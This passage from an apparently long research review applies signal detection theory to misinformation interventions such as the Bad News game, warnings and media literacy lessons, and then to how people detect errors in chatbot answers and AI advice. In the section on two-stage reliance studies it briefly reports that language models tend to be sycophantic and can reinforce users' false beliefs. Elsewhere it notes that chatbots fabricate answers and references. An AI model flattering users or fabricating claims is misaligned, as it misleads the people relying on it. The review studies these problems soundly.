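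He still has one doubt, because all the data came from the same extended research group. If the group's false items share obvious but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging ordinary news. The thirty-three experiments would then be much weaker evidence than thirty-three independent ones.

There are fewer results from other laboratories, and most are less favorable. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Graham and colleagues in which 353 Canadian undergraduates became more willing to reject news after playing Bad News, but no better at telling true news from false. The game also did not improve discernment in another experiment, with 282 Americans, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham ran that one with Seabrooke, so it comes from the critics' own group.

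Seabrooke and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss one favorable result. In a study of 516 Swedish school students by Axelsson and colleagues, including van der Linden, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after a session of Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues call this negligible because the effect size was 0.06. But if that figure is in standard deviations, as they treat it, a rise of 0.04 would imply a standard deviation of 0.67, which is impossible for a score that runs from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation was instead close to the 2019 study's, about 0.18, the students improved by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but not negligible. A better reason for caution is that the Swedish study had no control group and the students rated the same items twice.

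A separate meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, came out closer to the critics' view. It collected individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. In the main analysis, inoculation raised d' by only 0.002 and lowered c by 0.10, meaning that inoculated participants rejected items more readily. But that analysis included only 729 inoculated people, and the 95% interval for the change in d' runs from −0.13 to 0.14, so the true effect could be a modest improvement or a modest decline.

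### Why the analyses disagree

The two sides' findings on discernment may differ less than their wording suggests. In each of the four controlled experiments in the table, AUC changed more favorably among players than among controls, by 0.03 in one and by 0.01 in the others. At these levels of discernment, a difference of 0.01 in AUC corresponds to roughly 0.04 to 0.08 in d'. An experiment with 58 players has almost no chance of detecting a gain that small, and the differences could all be due to chance. If the gain is real, an analysis of tens of thousands of people could detect it.

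The choice of statistical model adds to this. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each person and then tested each experiment separately. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, in which the estimate for each experiment draws on data from the others. A small effect that recurs in many experiments therefore counts as evidence even if it is never significant in any one of them. The effect could recur because inoculation works or because the experiments used similar items, and the model can't separate these explanations.

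To calculate d', Sun and colleagues reduced every rating scale to two answers, true or false. On a scale with an odd number of points, the middle rating fits neither, so they treated it as missing and excluded the participants who gave it. This removed 28% of participants across the whole analysis. The exclusions may have removed information about inoculation in particular, because the Bad News experiments, which tested inoculation, used seven-point scales.

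The findings on response bias are harder to reconcile. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found shifts toward rejection of roughly half a standard deviation or more in all four controlled experiments, but Simchon and colleagues found no increase in bias. One likely reason is the choice of headlines. In an experiment with 480 players, those who rated one set of headlines before and after playing Bad News became more inclined to reject them, by 0.39 standard deviations, while those who rated a different set hardly changed (0.07). A later experiment with 968 players had the same pattern, with a shift of 0.19 on one set and a very slight shift toward acceptance on the other. A collection of experiments could therefore show general skepticism or none, depending on which kind of headline was more common in it.

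In the first 2021 experiment on Bad News, players were more inclined to reject news in the later tests than before the game, by 1.40 standard deviations, but people who had not played shifted too, by 0.55. Without that control group, the game would have appeared to cause the players' whole shift. Several of the studies that found more skepticism had no control group.

The analyses also cover different treatments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at the games Bad News and Go Viral!, while Simchon and colleagues included videos. Some formats may improve discernment while others mainly increase suspicion.

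Finally, success depends on what people are asked to recognize. Inoculation teaches people to spot techniques such as emotional or polarizing language, and in the Go Viral! study, people rated how manipulative an item was, not whether it was true. Someone with this training will also score well on a test of truth if the false items use those techniques and the true ones do not. But Seabrooke and colleagues cite research by Hart and colleagues that found highly polarized coverage in reputable newspapers. A reader who applied the lesson to those papers would reject true stories.

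Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News may do little for discernment because it teaches players almost nothing about recognizing true news. Some later versions added practice examples with feedback on players' answers. In an experiment with 882 players, discernment improved by 0.19 standard deviations and skepticism fell slightly, although there was no control group. Another experiment, with 419 players, found no significant change in discernment or skepticism.

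So Bad News may improve discernment slightly, but there is only weak evidence that the improvement is large or that the game makes people more skeptical whatever headlines they read. A more convincing test would come from a laboratory with no stake in the game and would use many true and false headlines in counterbalanced sets. Seabrooke and colleagues would also replace Tetris with a control game that has the same stories and scoring but no training in spotting fake news.

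### Warnings, tips and payment

Warnings and media literacy lessons are simpler than games but have raised the same concern. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Stafford cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, and gives it particular weight because the researchers were independent of the inoculation group and collected their own data.

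Sun and colleagues estimated how much several treatments changed d' and c. To make the estimates easier to interpret, the table expresses them as percentages for people who would reject 70% of false headlines and 30% of true ones without any treatment. The sign of c is converted as before.

| | Change in d' | Change in c | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
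| No treatment | | | 70% | 30% |
| Inoculation | 0.00 | −0.10 | 74% | 34% |
| Media literacy | +0.08 | −0.11 | 75% | 32% |
| Financial incentives | +0.20 | +0.02 | 73% | 26% |

Financial incentives do much better than the other two treatments when both true and false headlines are counted, because only they lead people to reject fewer true headlines. If only rejected false headlines were counted, media literacy would rank first and incentives last.

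Sun and colleagues conclude that media literacy training did not improve discernment. That is a little too firm, since the 95% interval for the change in d' (−0.002 to 0.161) only just includes zero, and the training may well have helped somewhat. Their conclusion about response bias is better supported because that interval excludes zero. The example suggests that the training increased the share of true headlines people rejected by about two percentage points.

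Accuracy prompts, which remind people to think about whether a headline is true, had no clear effect on either measure. Feedback had no clear effect either, but only 57 people received it, so that result is very weak evidence.

### How people judge news without training

If money improves discernment, some people can tell true headlines from false ones better than they usually do. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is a meta-analysis of how well people judge news without training or warnings. It combines 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

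Pfänder and Altay measured discernment as the difference between the average accuracy ratings of true and false news. The difference was 1.12 standard deviations, and people rated true news as more accurate in 298 of the 303 results. Like other difference scores, this one partly depends on how people use the rating scale. But where Pfänder and Altay had the individual ratings, they reached the same main findings using d' and c.

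Pfänder and Altay also compared the errors people made on each kind of news. They give the example of one study in which people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another in which people accept 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 points and d' is 0.84 in both studies. But people in the first study err more on true news, wrongly rejecting half of it, while people in the second err more on false news, wrongly accepting half of it. Pfänder and Altay call it a skepticism bias when people err more on true news than on false news.

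Skepticism bias was small on average (0.32 standard deviations) and appeared in 203 of the 303 results. In the 22 papers with individual data, about 80% of participants rated true news above false news, but only 59% erred on the side of skepticism.

Pfänder and Altay take this to mean that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news. That may be right for the headlines in these studies, but the bias depends heavily on how researchers choose headlines. Most studies took their false headlines from fact-checking websites. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and afterward either they or fact-checkers decided which were true. In those studies, discernment was lower and the bias went the other way, toward believing too much.

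The same people could produce both results without becoming any more or less willing to reject a headline. Suppose they reject any headline that causes more than 0.5 units of doubt, and that true headlines cause 0 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. They will reject 31% of the true headlines. If the false headlines are fairly blatant and cause 1.5 units on average, people will accept only 16% of them and look too skeptical. If the false headlines are subtler and cause 0.6 units on average, people will accept 46% of them and look gullible.

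The skepticism bias also seems to depend on how researchers present the news. It was 0.23 in studies that showed only the text of a headline, and larger in studies that added a picture, as a social media post would. The study setting may also raise discernment, because asking people whether a headline is accurate draws their attention to accuracy. They may be less careful when they scroll through a feed.

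Pfänder and Altay have since used signal detection theory to study treatments. Their plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), is to estimate the change in d' and c for each experiment and then combine the results. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (June 2025), they presented partial results from 13 experiments with about 18,700 participants. The experiments tested media literacy lessons, labels on headlines and similar treatments, but none of the inoculation games. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was not yet clear whether such treatments help people discriminate or only make them more skeptical.

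### Believing what suits one's side

A single measure of response bias can hide that people are suspicious of some claims and trusting toward others. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue that people fall for misinformation for different reasons, which call for different remedies. People may be poor at telling true claims from false ones, too ready to accept claims in general, or more ready to accept claims that fit their existing views.

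This last factor is a difference between two criteria. For example, a reader might have a d' of 1.2 for all political news, but a c of 0.3 for stories that favor his party and −0.3 for stories that favor the other one.

| | False stories rejected | True stories rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Favor his party | 62% | 18% |
| Favor the other party | 82% | 38% |

He believes more than a third of the false stories that suit him and rejects more than a third of the true stories that don't. His average c is zero, so it doesn't show this bias, and he tells true from false equally well for both kinds of story. A warning that made him more suspicious of everything would reduce the first error and increase the second, but he would favor the stories that suit him just as much.

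Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis fits this account well. In 31 groups of participants, researchers had compared news that favored people's own political side with news that favored the other side. Discernment was about the same for both, but people had a skepticism bias of 0.58 standard deviations toward opposing news, compared with −0.20 toward news that favored their own side. Pfänder and Altay infer that people are too skeptical of opposing news, not too gullible about news they like. The gap between the two figures is well established, but the inference is less secure. The 95% interval for the −0.20 figure runs from −0.42 to 0.01, so some gullibility is quite possible. Both figures would also probably have been lower with subtler false headlines.

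*Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan et al., 2024) combined 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 experiments. People who did well on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false, but their judgments also depended more on whether a story suited their politics.

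## Applying the theory to chatbot answers: what carries over and what changes

Chatbot users, like people reading headlines, have to decide what to accept, so several researchers have proposed using signal detection theory to study how people catch AI errors. The formulas carry over unchanged. But chatbot users may already have an answer, one reply can mix true and false claims, and users can check a reply before they reject it. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a rejection and which answers to include.

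### Catching AI errors as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI systems in high-risk settings. They argue that supervision reduces risk only if people reliably detect errors.

Langer and colleagues suggest that features of the task, the system and the person may affect both sensitivity (discernment) and response bias. For example, a supervisor who can open the documents behind an output has more evidence, which should improve her sensitivity. If her employer punishes only missed errors, she has a reason to flag more outputs as wrong, even if she cannot tell which ones are.

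They also count unfair outputs as errors, so researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits. Some chatbot answers raise the same difficulty. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, a researcher must choose a standard for good advice before scoring the person's decision to accept or reject the answer.

Even a supervisor who detects an error may not be able to act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that supervisors need enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. A clerk who recognizes a wrong output but has no authority to override it would be scored as having missed it, although his discernment was fine.

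*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using the theory to compare how much users trust a language model with how trustworthy it is. It focuses on nuclear power and describes two failures, misusing unreliable models and not using reliable ones. As described, both failures concern whole models rather than single answers. An engineer could always choose the more reliable of two models and still not know which of its answers were wrong.

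### Overreliance and underreliance as misses and false alarms

In research on AI advice, people show appropriate reliance when they avoid both overreliance (misses) and underreliance (false alarms).

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, though some of the others measured underreliance under a different name. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which combines both kinds of mistake in one number. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether the AI was right.

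Ten of the 22 studies used two ratios that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

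| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Hit |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Miss (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | False alarm (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct acceptance |

In these cases, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the hit rate, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 1 minus the false alarm rate. The formulas from signal detection theory become:

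d' = z(RSR) + z(RAIR)

c = ½ [z(RAIR) − z(RSR)]

If a treatment raises one ratio and lowers the other, it has probably changed how readily people follow advice. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than participants whose explanations had none. They followed the AI more readily both when it was right and when it was wrong.

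A single score for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, people can raise the score by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

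Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use another combined score, the rate at which people follow true advice divided by the rate at which they follow false advice, or (1 − F) / (1 − H) in this report's notation. A score of 1 means people follow both equally often, and a higher score is supposed to mean more appropriate reliance.

Above 1, however, the score also depends on the criterion. The users in the earlier warning example had a d' of 1.03 throughout, but their score would have risen from 1.5 when they rejected 40% of false answers and 10% of true ones, to 1.95 at 60% and 22%, and to 4 at 90% and 60%. Blanket skepticism alone can therefore raise the score a great deal, so the two ratios behind it are more informative.

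### What the two-stage design isolates

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to answer before they saw the AI's advice. The first answer shows what a person would have decided alone, so if they then switch to the AI's answer, the advice is very likely the reason.

If a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that she may have agreed based on her own judgment. Researchers therefore usually analyze only disagreements, in which she has to choose between her own judgment and the AI's.

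Bo and colleagues also had a practical reason for asking people to answer first. Their participants were online workers with no stake in the questions, and answering before seeing the advice made them think about the task. The researchers think showing the advice immediately can make overreliance look artificially high.

Excluding cases where the person and the AI agreed can greatly change the results. *Beyond AI advice* analyzed ten data sets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice but also 66% of its right advice.

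Rejection rates can also be calculated with the omitted cases included, those in which people initially agreed with the AI. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong in 23, and people initially disagreed with it in 13 of those. It was right in the other 77, and people initially disagreed in 21. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, as the analysis assumes, people rejected 45% of all wrong advice and 18% of all right advice.

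| Cases counted | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| All cases | 45% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The same decisions make people look suspicious in the first row and trusting in the second. These are averages over very different tasks, so the exact values mean little, but the reversal shows that the two rows measure different things. The first row measures how well people know when to give way to the AI, while the second measures how well their final decisions separate right advice from wrong advice, including when they already knew the answer. Headline studies are closer to the second row because they include headlines that people already believed. The value of c from a two-stage experiment is therefore not comparable with c from a headline study.

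The dropped cases may be especially important for chatbots. In 10 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models tend to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users, which can reinforce users' existing beliefs. A user whose false belief is confirmed by a chatbot may become more certain of it and never look it up. A two-stage analysis would exclude this case because the user and the chatbot agreed.

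When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong in different ways. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave these cases out. Bo and colleagues count them as correct self-reliance if the person keeps her own answer, since switching would not have helped. Relative self-reliance may therefore not mean the same thing in two studies that report it. In one of Bo and colleagues' tasks, which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. Many of them could therefore score a hit by rejecting one wrong answer and keeping another.

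The design also assumes that people have an answer to fall back on. That assumption holds for a student who works through a problem before checking it with a chatbot. But someone who asks which tax form to file may have no answer of her own, so if she rejects the chatbot's, she still doesn't know which form to use.

### Relying too often or on the wrong answers

The usual measures count following false advice as overreliance, even if following it was reasonable at the time, for example because the AI was nearly always right about such questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI are each to be right.

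They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. If it is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, she relies on the AI too much. If it is lower, she relies on it too little. They then divide what she loses into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − B) / Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's score and B is the person's. R<sub>m</sub> is the score of someone who follows the AI as often as the person does but chooses the best cases in which to do so. Δ is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case rather than always following the AI or never following it, whichever of those two scores better.

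Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 about history and 50 about local buses. The chatbot is right in 40 of the history disagreements but only 15 of the bus ones, and only the subject indicates who is right. The ideal decision-maker follows the chatbot on history and the user on buses, and gets 40 + 35 = 75 right. Always following the chatbot would get 55 right and never following it would get 45, so Δ is 75 − 55 = 20.

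The user follows the chatbot 40 times on history and 30 times on buses, and on average she gets 57 right. If she had still followed it 70 times but included all 50 history questions, she would have averaged 67. Her reliance loss is therefore (75 − 67) / 20, or 0.40, and her discrimination loss is (67 − 57) / 20, or 0.50. She could reduce the reliance loss by following the chatbot less often, but to reduce the discrimination loss she has to learn which subjects it is good at.

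This split resembles the one between response bias and discernment but is not equivalent to it. If the user always followed the chatbot, she would get 55 right, the only possible score at that reliance level. Her discrimination loss would therefore be zero, even though she had not distinguished good advice from bad. Discrimination loss measures how much accuracy a person loses through poor choices at their current reliance level, so a low value does not prove good discernment.

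Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it in the wrong cases reduced their performance much more. Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the experiment's own results, which set a demanding standard, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one.

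In a study by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. A reanalysis shows that always following the AI was nearly the best possible strategy. Good judgment about when to follow it could add very little, so an experiment like this can reveal little about how good people's judgment is.

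### One source and many claims

Headlines come from many outlets, and a reader can use the outlet's name or a headline's sensational style as a clue to its accuracy. A chatbot's answers all come from one source and, as Blanchard and colleagues note, can sound equally confident whether they are true or false, so users may have fewer clues.

Users can learn from a chatbot's track record. If they learn only how often it is wrong, their suspicion of everything it says may rise or fall. If they learn which kinds of answer are often wrong, they can become more discerning. Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of doubt category-based skepticism. They contrast it with output-based skepticism, which comes from something in the answer itself, such as a contradiction.

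Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 references, of which 40 are false, and 100 definitions, of which 10 are false. She cannot tell true answers from false ones within either group. But she knows that references are more often false, so she rejects 60% of them and only 10% of the definitions. Altogether she rejects 50% of the false answers and 30% of the true ones, which gives a d' of 0.52.

A user who knows which categories of content chatbots tend to get wrong can discern errors across categories, yet show no discernment if a researcher tests her only on references. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the category of content, so we don't know how much users benefit from this kind of knowledge.

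The unit of judgment also matters, because a headline usually makes one main claim while a chatbot's answer may make ten. Ibrahim and colleagues note that answers can be partly correct. If a user rejects an answer with nine true claims and one false one, a study that scores whole answers would record a hit, even though the user also rejected the nine true claims.

Whether we score single claims or whole answers also changes d'. Suppose a user rejects 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones, which gives a d' of 1.90. Suppose also that she rejects an answer if she doubts any claim in it, and that her doubts about different claims are independent. She will then reject 75% of ten-claim answers that contain one false claim and 40% of those that are entirely true, because each true claim is another chance for a false alarm. Her d' for whole answers is 0.92.

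The error rate is also higher for whole answers than for single claims. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one false claim. A researcher therefore needs to decide in advance whether to score claims, whole answers or only the point the user asked about. That point is usually the most relevant to a user with a particular question.

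### Doubting, checking and using an answer

People in a headline study usually have to judge from what is on the screen, while a chatbot user can doubt an answer and look it up before deciding. The distinction Blanchard and colleagues draw between skepticism, verification and reliance therefore matters more for chatbot answers. Recording only whether people accept or reject an answer measures reliance, but it does not show whether a person who accepted a false answer never doubted it, doubted it but used it anyway, or looked it up and found nothing wrong.

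Blanchard and colleagues also separate attempted from successful verification, because a check can falsely reassure a reader. A reader who trusts an invented reference because its DOI opens a real article has attempted verification but not succeeded.

All 18 studies in their review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Researchers often try to make people more doubtful or more likely to check, then record only whether those people relied on the answer. If reliance falls, the researchers infer that doubt or checking must have changed.

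The same change in suspicion can also look very different when users check answers. Suppose the users in the warning example look up every answer they doubt instead of rejecting it, and each check is correct 90% of the time.

| | False answers doubted | True answers doubted | False answers rejected after checking | True answers rejected after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 10% | 36% | 1% |
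| After the warning | 60% | 22% | 54% | 2% |

Discernment from reading alone is the same in both rows, but users make much better final decisions after the warning. They reject 50% more false answers and still reject hardly any true ones. However, if half the answers are false, users now have to look up 41% of all answers instead of 25%.

Blanket skepticism can therefore be much more useful when it leads people to check. In this example, d' for the final decisions is about 2, nearly twice what users achieve by reading alone, because the decisions also reflect what users learned from checking. An experiment that forbids checking cannot show this benefit. If checking is allowed but only the final decision is recorded, researchers may mistake access to a good source for skill at recognizing false answers.

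To separate the two, researchers could ask people how doubtful they are of an answer before they check it, then record which answers they look up, what they find and what they finally decide. But asking about doubt may itself prompt people to assess the answer, since Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom assess whether something is true unless prompted. Behavioral records, such as which sources a user opened and whether she revised her answer, avoid that prompt, but they do not show doubts she never acted on.

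## Experiments with warnings, lessons and calls for skepticism

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" costs a company almost nothing, and a short lesson costs a school little more, so both are natural first attempts at helping people catch false answers. But a general warning doesn't identify which answers are false. It can improve discernment only by making people look harder at each answer or use knowledge they would otherwise have ignored. If looking harder reveals nothing, the warning can only lower the criterion for calling an answer false.

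### Ratings of true and false answers after a warning

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran an early test with 419 American adults. For each of 54 general questions, they had GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, write one true answer, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. In one example, the minor fabrication changed "white" to a "pale violet hue", and the major one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were keeping the color secret.

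Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half the participants saw this notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Average rating | True answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
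| With the warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer but hardly changed ratings of true ones. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the share of answers rejected rose from 25% to 32% for minor fabrications and from 48% to 57% for major ones. Nahar and colleagues concluded that the warning improved detection and that the result eased concern about blind skepticism.

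The paper also describes participants as performing near or below chance. Two of the five ratings counted as correct for a false answer, so random guessing would be correct 40% of the time, and participants chose those ratings less often than that for minor fabrications. This low hit rate doesn't show that they couldn't tell true answers from false ones. They rated true answers clearly higher, so they could tell them apart to some extent but were reluctant to call an answer inaccurate.

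The difference between the warning's effects on true and false answers was statistically significant (p = .008) but small, accounting for about 1% of the relevant variation in ratings. It may also depend on how the researchers produced the false answers. They asked the model to fabricate, and some of the results contained alarming claims or words like "surprisingly" that a careful reader could notice, but a false detail such as an invented birthday has no such signs. The researchers had also told all participants that the texts could include hallucinations, so the warning was partly a reminder and might have a larger effect on people who hadn't been told.

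### What "no significant effect" leaves open

For true answers, the difference between the two groups had a p-value of .67. If the warning had no effect on these answers, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 67% of the time. The warning may still have had an effect, since a study with few participants or noisy ratings can easily miss one.

Researchers can show that an effect is negligible with an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large the effect would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect of that size. Nahar and colleagues did not report one, but their figures allow a rough check. The warning raised the average rating of true answers by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.12, so a drop of more than a tenth of a point is unlikely. That is fairly reassuring, since the ratings of minor and major fabrications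 fell by more, 0.16 and 0.26 points.

But a small drop in the average can go with a noticeable rise in false alarms. Suppose that without a warning, people give true answers these ratings:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true answers | 4% | 9% | 15% | 28% | 44% |

The average is 3.99, close to what Nahar and colleagues found. The increases in their hit rates correspond to lowering the criterion for a rating of 1 or 2 by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the warning had shifted every boundary between ratings by that much, the average for true answers would have dropped by 0.22 points, which the data rule out. But the warning may have made people readier to call an answer inaccurate without making them less willing to give a 4 or 5. Shifting only the two lowest boundaries would lower the average by 0.07 points, which is inside the interval, and raise the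 share of true answers rated 1 or 2 from 13% to 18%.

The average ratings are evidence against a general drop in belief, but they don't quite rule out a modest increase in how often people rejected true answers. Comparing the false alarm rates with and without the warning would test this more directly.

A nonsignificant result does not rule out a benefit or a harm. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) studied 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a lesson, illustrated with screenshots of hallucinations, on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The students then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each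 solution.

| | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

In Puppart and Aru's study, the hit rate rose from 44% to 51% with the lesson, but students also rejected nearly twice as many right solutions. The values of d' and c, calculated from the group rates, suggest that the lesson made students more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Counting only caught errors would have made the lesson look mildly helpful.

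The sample is too small to support much of that. The 7-point drop in overreliance was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so the title's claim that the lesson does not reduce overreliance is too strong. The increase in rejections of correct solutions was significant, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points. A rough interval for the change in d' runs from −1.0 to 0.3, so discernment may have fallen a lot or improved slightly.

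Two of the four correct solutions in the study drew 31 of the 41 rejections, so other puzzles might have given a very different false alarm rate. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. This removed inattentive students only from the lesson group, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

Students in this study who rejected ChatGPT's solution didn't necessarily think it was wrong. Rejecting it let them solve the puzzle themselves, and some may have preferred that. In 47 of the 69 cases where students rejected a wrong solution, they then chose another wrong answer.

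Puppart and Aru also measured how long students took to decide. Students who spent longer on wrong solutions rejected more of them, and the same was true of right solutions. This is only a correlation, but it gives no sign that the slower students were more discerning.

### Asking people to be skeptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, explicitly asked some participants to be skeptical. Across four small experiments, 131 people classified 216 images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, while others decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that these errors could be obvious to humans and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when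 to rely on the AI.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Call for skepticism | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

By these rates, the instruction changed almost nothing. Peters and Scharlau's main analysis is a little less favorable to the instruction. They also used d', but to measure how well people classified the images rather than how well they judged the advice. Right advice raised d' by about 1.4 in the skeptical group and 1.5 in the other group. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups excluded zero with right advice but not with wrong advice. They concluded that the call for skepticism had reduced the benefit of right advice and, at most, slightly reduced the harm of wrong advice.

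That conclusion may be more precise than the data allow. The intervals are surprisingly narrow for groups of 61 and 70 people whose scores varied widely, so they may not fully account for chance differences between the people in each group. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit that Peters and Scharlau expected.

They did calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data and can therefore support the absence of an effect. The observed rejection rates were about 12 times as probable for wrong advice, and 25 times for right advice, if the instruction made no difference than if it did. These figures overstate the evidence because the calculation treats 28,296 decisions by 131 people as independent. Still, nothing in the rates suggests that the instruction had much effect.

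Participants who reported more distrust lost less accuracy when the advice was wrong, but they also gained less when it was right. We would expect this if distrustful people had a lower criterion rather than better discernment.

People can also come to trust an AI less without changing how they use its advice. During an experiment, Peters and Scharlau lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from about 90% to 45%, then restored it. Participants noticed the drop and reported less trust, which did not recover when the accuracy did. But their performance with the advice returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they were using it much as before.

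Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found a similar gap between people's trust in AI and its influence on them. They had people read a misleading AI-generated article, some of them after seeing a message about how unreliable AI can be. According to the Royal Society's media release, the message reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but not the article's effect on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer didn't reduce that effect either, but a correction that dealt with the article's content did. Unlike the disclaimer and the message, the correction gave readers a reason to reject the article's particular claims.

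In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 fourth-year medical students three patient cases, each deliberately written to fit two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback that appeared to come from ChatGPT argued for the other. Some students saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." with this feedback. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how students responded to the advice. Because both diagnoses fit each case, neither following nor rejecting the advice was clearly a mistake. The trial can therefore show whether a warning makes students less willing to follow ChatGPT, but not whether it makes them better at recognizing bad advice.

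### Warnings when people can check by looking

Warnings have worked best in a task where people could easily see for themselves whether the AI was wrong. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. For some participants, more dark cells than light ones meant the patient was ill, and for others it meant the opposite. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It gave the wrong diagnosis for ten of them, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colors.

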